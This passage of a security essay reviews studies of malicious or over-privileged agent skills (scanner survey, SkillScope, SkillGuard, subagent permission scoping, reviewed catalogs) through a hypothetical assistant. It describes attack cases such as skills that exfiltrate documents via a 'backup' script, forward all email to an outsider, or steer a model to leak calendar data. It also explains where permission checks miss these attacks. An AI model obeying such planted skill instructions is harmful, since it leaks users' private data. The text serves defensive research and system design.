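1. A language model read every file in the skill, and fixed checks looked for signs such as hard-coded passwords and invisible characters.
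2. The scanner checked whether the skill's dependencies existed and had fixed versions.
3. An agent ran the skill in a sandbox that recorded its processes, tool calls and network traffic. This step covered all but three listings.
4. For most listings, a model from a different company assessed the recording.

| Finding | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| At least one elevated capability | 70% |
| Evidence of shell execution | 50% |
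| Evidence of reading files | 35% |
| Evidence of network access | 31% |
| Evidence of access to credentials | 13% |
| Suspicious or malicious verdict | 5.4% |

The capability figures describe what a skill's files suggest it could do. In the sandbox, only about one listing in twelve used a shell, partly because a single session uses few of a skill's instructions. The threat verdicts are judgments about intent. Roughly a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were offensive security tools, which both attackers and professional testers use, so the share of skills that secretly attack their users is probably below 5.4%.

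Searching only for malice would miss many skills that deserve attention. At the two highest levels of exposure, the study found 1,306 listings with a benign verdict and 315 with a suspicious or malicious one. A careless author can write instructions that lead the model to send out private data.

The shell figure also shows a drawback of a narrow set of tools. If Ana's developer opened the catalog to marketplace skills, about half of them might not work fully without a shell. Users would ask for one, and adding it would give the model access to all 40,000 of Ana's files.

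The study has serious limits. Pandey and colleagues work partly for Metano Labs, the company that makes the scanner, and no outside group checked its verdicts. They don't report how many flagged listings were false alarms. When they rescanned 89 listings, 84% got the same verdict. The sample doesn't represent either marketplace as a whole, and one publisher accounts for 266 listings.

There is better evidence that the scanner missed few threats. Reviewers read 140 randomly chosen listings labeled benign in full and found no threats, which puts the miss rate below about 2.1% at 95% confidence.

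### SkillScope: limits that depend on the task

The same action may be right for one request and wrong for another. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that tracks periods of focused work. A user asks for a graph of the last seven days, but the skill also directs the agent to send the report to a Telegram account and to collect network settings and command history. Sending the report would be fine if the user had asked to share it.

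Wu and colleagues call a sensitive action over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorize it or if the task succeeds without it. Their program, SkillScope, looks for such actions in three stages:

1. It maps the skill's instructions and script operations, and picks out actions that don't seem to fit the skill's stated purpose.
2. It writes user requests that should lead to each of these actions and runs the skill twice per request, once as written and once without the action. A language model then judges whether the request authorized the action and whether the task needed it.
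3. It rewrites the skill so that a confirmed action happens only under a condition, such as the user having asked to send the report.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 200 skills they had labeled by hand, half of which had over-privileged actions. SkillScope found 95 of those 100 and wrongly flagged six others. The rewriting then reduced the number of over-privileged cases from 472 to 54, or by 88.56%, where a case is a particular action under a particular request. SkillScope had failed to confirm another 35 cases, and counting them, the reduction is about 82%.

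Agents could still complete all 249 legitimate test tasks after the rewriting, compared with 144 when Wu and colleagues deleted the offending actions instead. The whole process used about 46,700 tokens per skill. A marketplace would run it once for each version of a skill, not each time someone loads the skill.

However, SkillScope writes the new conditions into the skill's instructions, so the model has to interpret them. Wu and colleagues found that agents sometimes overlooked a condition among other complicated text. The rewriting therefore lowers p(a) but removes nothing from R(T). In Ana's assistant, expense-report could contain the sentence "Email the report only if the user asks". This would correct a careless author's mistake, but the dispatcher would still send any email the model requested.

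### SkillGuard: permissions checked before each tool call

Pan and colleagues' system, SkillGuard, checks permissions outside the model. Each skill has a manifest file that lists the permissions it needs. An entry can allow an action, deny it or require the user's confirmation, and it can add constraints such as a permitted folder. The manifest limits what the agent may do without further approval, whereas in Claude Code the allowed-tools field only removes approval prompts.

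Before each tool call runs, SkillGuard translates it into a permission and looks for a matching entry. A single shell command can do many things, so a separate model reads the command and any scripts it would run, then lists the permissions they require.

In one test, a skill for editing Word documents contained an extra step that ran a "backup" script written to send the document to an attacker's server. SkillGuard blocked the script because the manifest didn't include permission to post data to the web, so the model didn't have to detect anything wrong.

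Pan and colleagues repeated their 50-skill test with SkillGuard switched on. Two of the researchers had written the manifests by hand from the safe versions of the skills. The test approved every declared permission automatically, although a real user might have refused some.

| Result across the three agents | Without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that blended in | 53 of 150 succeeded | 31 of 150 succeeded |
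| Attacks written bluntly | 55 of 150 succeeded | 27 of 150 succeeded |
| Legitimate tasks | 108 of 124 completed | 100 of 124 completed |

Codex CLI accounted for the entire loss of eight legitimate tasks. Token use rose by an average of 24.7%. Running time fell by 43% in Claude Code, which tended to stop after a refusal, but rose by 42% in Gemini CLI and 92% in Codex CLI, which tended to try again or make a new plan.

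More than half of the blended-in attacks that worked before still worked. Many needed only permissions that the skill legitimately had. For example, one malicious version of an email skill directed the agent to forward every incoming message to an outside address. The manifest had to allow sending email, so SkillGuard did not block the forwarding. Another attack replaced politically sensitive words in a document, using the same file permissions as any other edit.

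Ana's assistant would have the same gap. If the manifest allows send_email without restrictions so that expense-report can send the finished report, the model can also send her appointments to a stranger. Restricting the recipient would help, for instance by allowing only the accounts department's address while the model is working on an expense report. Pan and colleagues suggest a similar limit for network permissions, with a list of permitted domains.

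The test also assumed that the author wrote the manifest honestly. A malicious author would declare every permission the attack needed, so someone else has to write the manifest or check it. Even ordinary authors are unreliable. Of the 770 listings in the October study that declared any tools, 59% understated what their files could do.

### Fewer tools for each subtask

A host can also divide the work among subagents and give each one only the tools it needs. *From Procedures to Permissions* (November 2026) trains models to choose each subagent's permissions. Its training data comes from skills, because a skill often describes which tools and files each step of a job requires.

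The method first uses a language model to turn a skill into a practice task and a step-by-step procedure. An agent then carries out the procedure through subagents, giving each one specific tools and files. Another model discards runs that fail the task or break their access limits. This left 2,871 of 4,413 runs as training examples. The examples omit the procedure, so the trained model has to infer the permissions from the task alone.

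The main test was ClawArena-Team, a benchmark for managing subagents. Precision measures how well the main agent avoids granting permissions a subtask doesn't need.

| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of tool permissions | 59.9% | 73.3% |
| Precision of file permissions | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| Tasks completed | 45.0% | 56.6% |

In one task, a subagent had to compare two satellite images. The untrained model gave it the whole image folder and three tools, while the trained model gave it the two images, one metadata file and one reading tool. Training on examples that omitted the permissions lowered precision below the untrained model's, so practice at delegating wasn't enough to improve it.

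These tests measured ordinary work, so the gains may not carry over to malicious skills. A system that took permissions directly from a skill's steps could grant access to a private key because a step requested it. The trained model chooses permissions itself, but malicious text could still influence its choice. The host should therefore set maximum permissions for each subagent that the main agent can't exceed.

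Ana's host could run travel-plan in a subagent that has read_skill and list_events but not send_email. Malicious text could lead the subagent to read her calendar, but the subagent would have no tool for sending it anywhere. However, its answer goes back to the main agent, which can send email, and that answer could contain the attacker's instructions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* lists such spread between agents as a separate category of threat. A confirmation dialog that shows Ana an email's recipient and text would give her a chance to stop it.

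### A pinned and reviewed catalog

Ana's catalog is small enough for a simpler defense. A pinned catalog contains specific versions of skills, so the developer can have someone read each version before it ships. Content can change after review, so an approval should cover only the version the reviewer read, and a digest check can enforce this.

At the recommended maximum length, the three skills total about 11,000 words, which a person can read in about an hour. The reviewer can apply SkillScope's two questions by hand, checking for every step that would lead to a tool call whether Ana's request would authorize the call and whether the task needs it. An instruction to send the report to accounts may pass, but one to copy in an unfamiliar address should not.

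Reading a skill's files probably finds more threats than a trial run in a sandbox. In the October study, one or both methods flagged 336 listings as threats. The model that read the files flagged 303 of them, and the assessment of the sandbox run flagged 44. Some of these may be false alarms, but a trial run can easily miss an instruction that applies only to certain requests.

Checking a skill's popularity is a poor substitute for reading the skill. On SkillsMP, 6.6% of listings in the most popular group showed signs of a threat, compared with 5.8% in the least popular group.

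Skills with scripts also need pinned dependencies. Of the 2,871 listings that declared a dependency, 2,830 had at least one without a fixed version. Ana's three skills have no scripts, so this doesn't affect her.

This defense doesn't scale to a marketplace with hundreds of thousands of skills, or to users who want to install whatever they find. Even in Ana's case, a reviewer may miss something, and a model may misapply a benign instruction.

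### Two entries in the review

The developer's claim that read_skill adds no host capability is still correct, but the text it returns can make misuse of list_events or send_email more likely. A review should record both findings because they need different evidence. Reviewers can verify the first from the host's code, while the risk of misuse depends on the skills' text, the model and its other tools.

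The note on the change could therefore read: "This change adds read_skill and no new host capabilities. Skill text can influence calls to list_events and send_email. We reviewed all three skills, and the host accepts only the versions we reviewed."

The second finding can become outdated even if nobody edits read_skill or the skills. If the developer later gives the assistant a shell, an overlooked, previously harmless instruction in expense-report could expose Ana's private key. Any change to the assistant's tools should prompt another review of the catalog.
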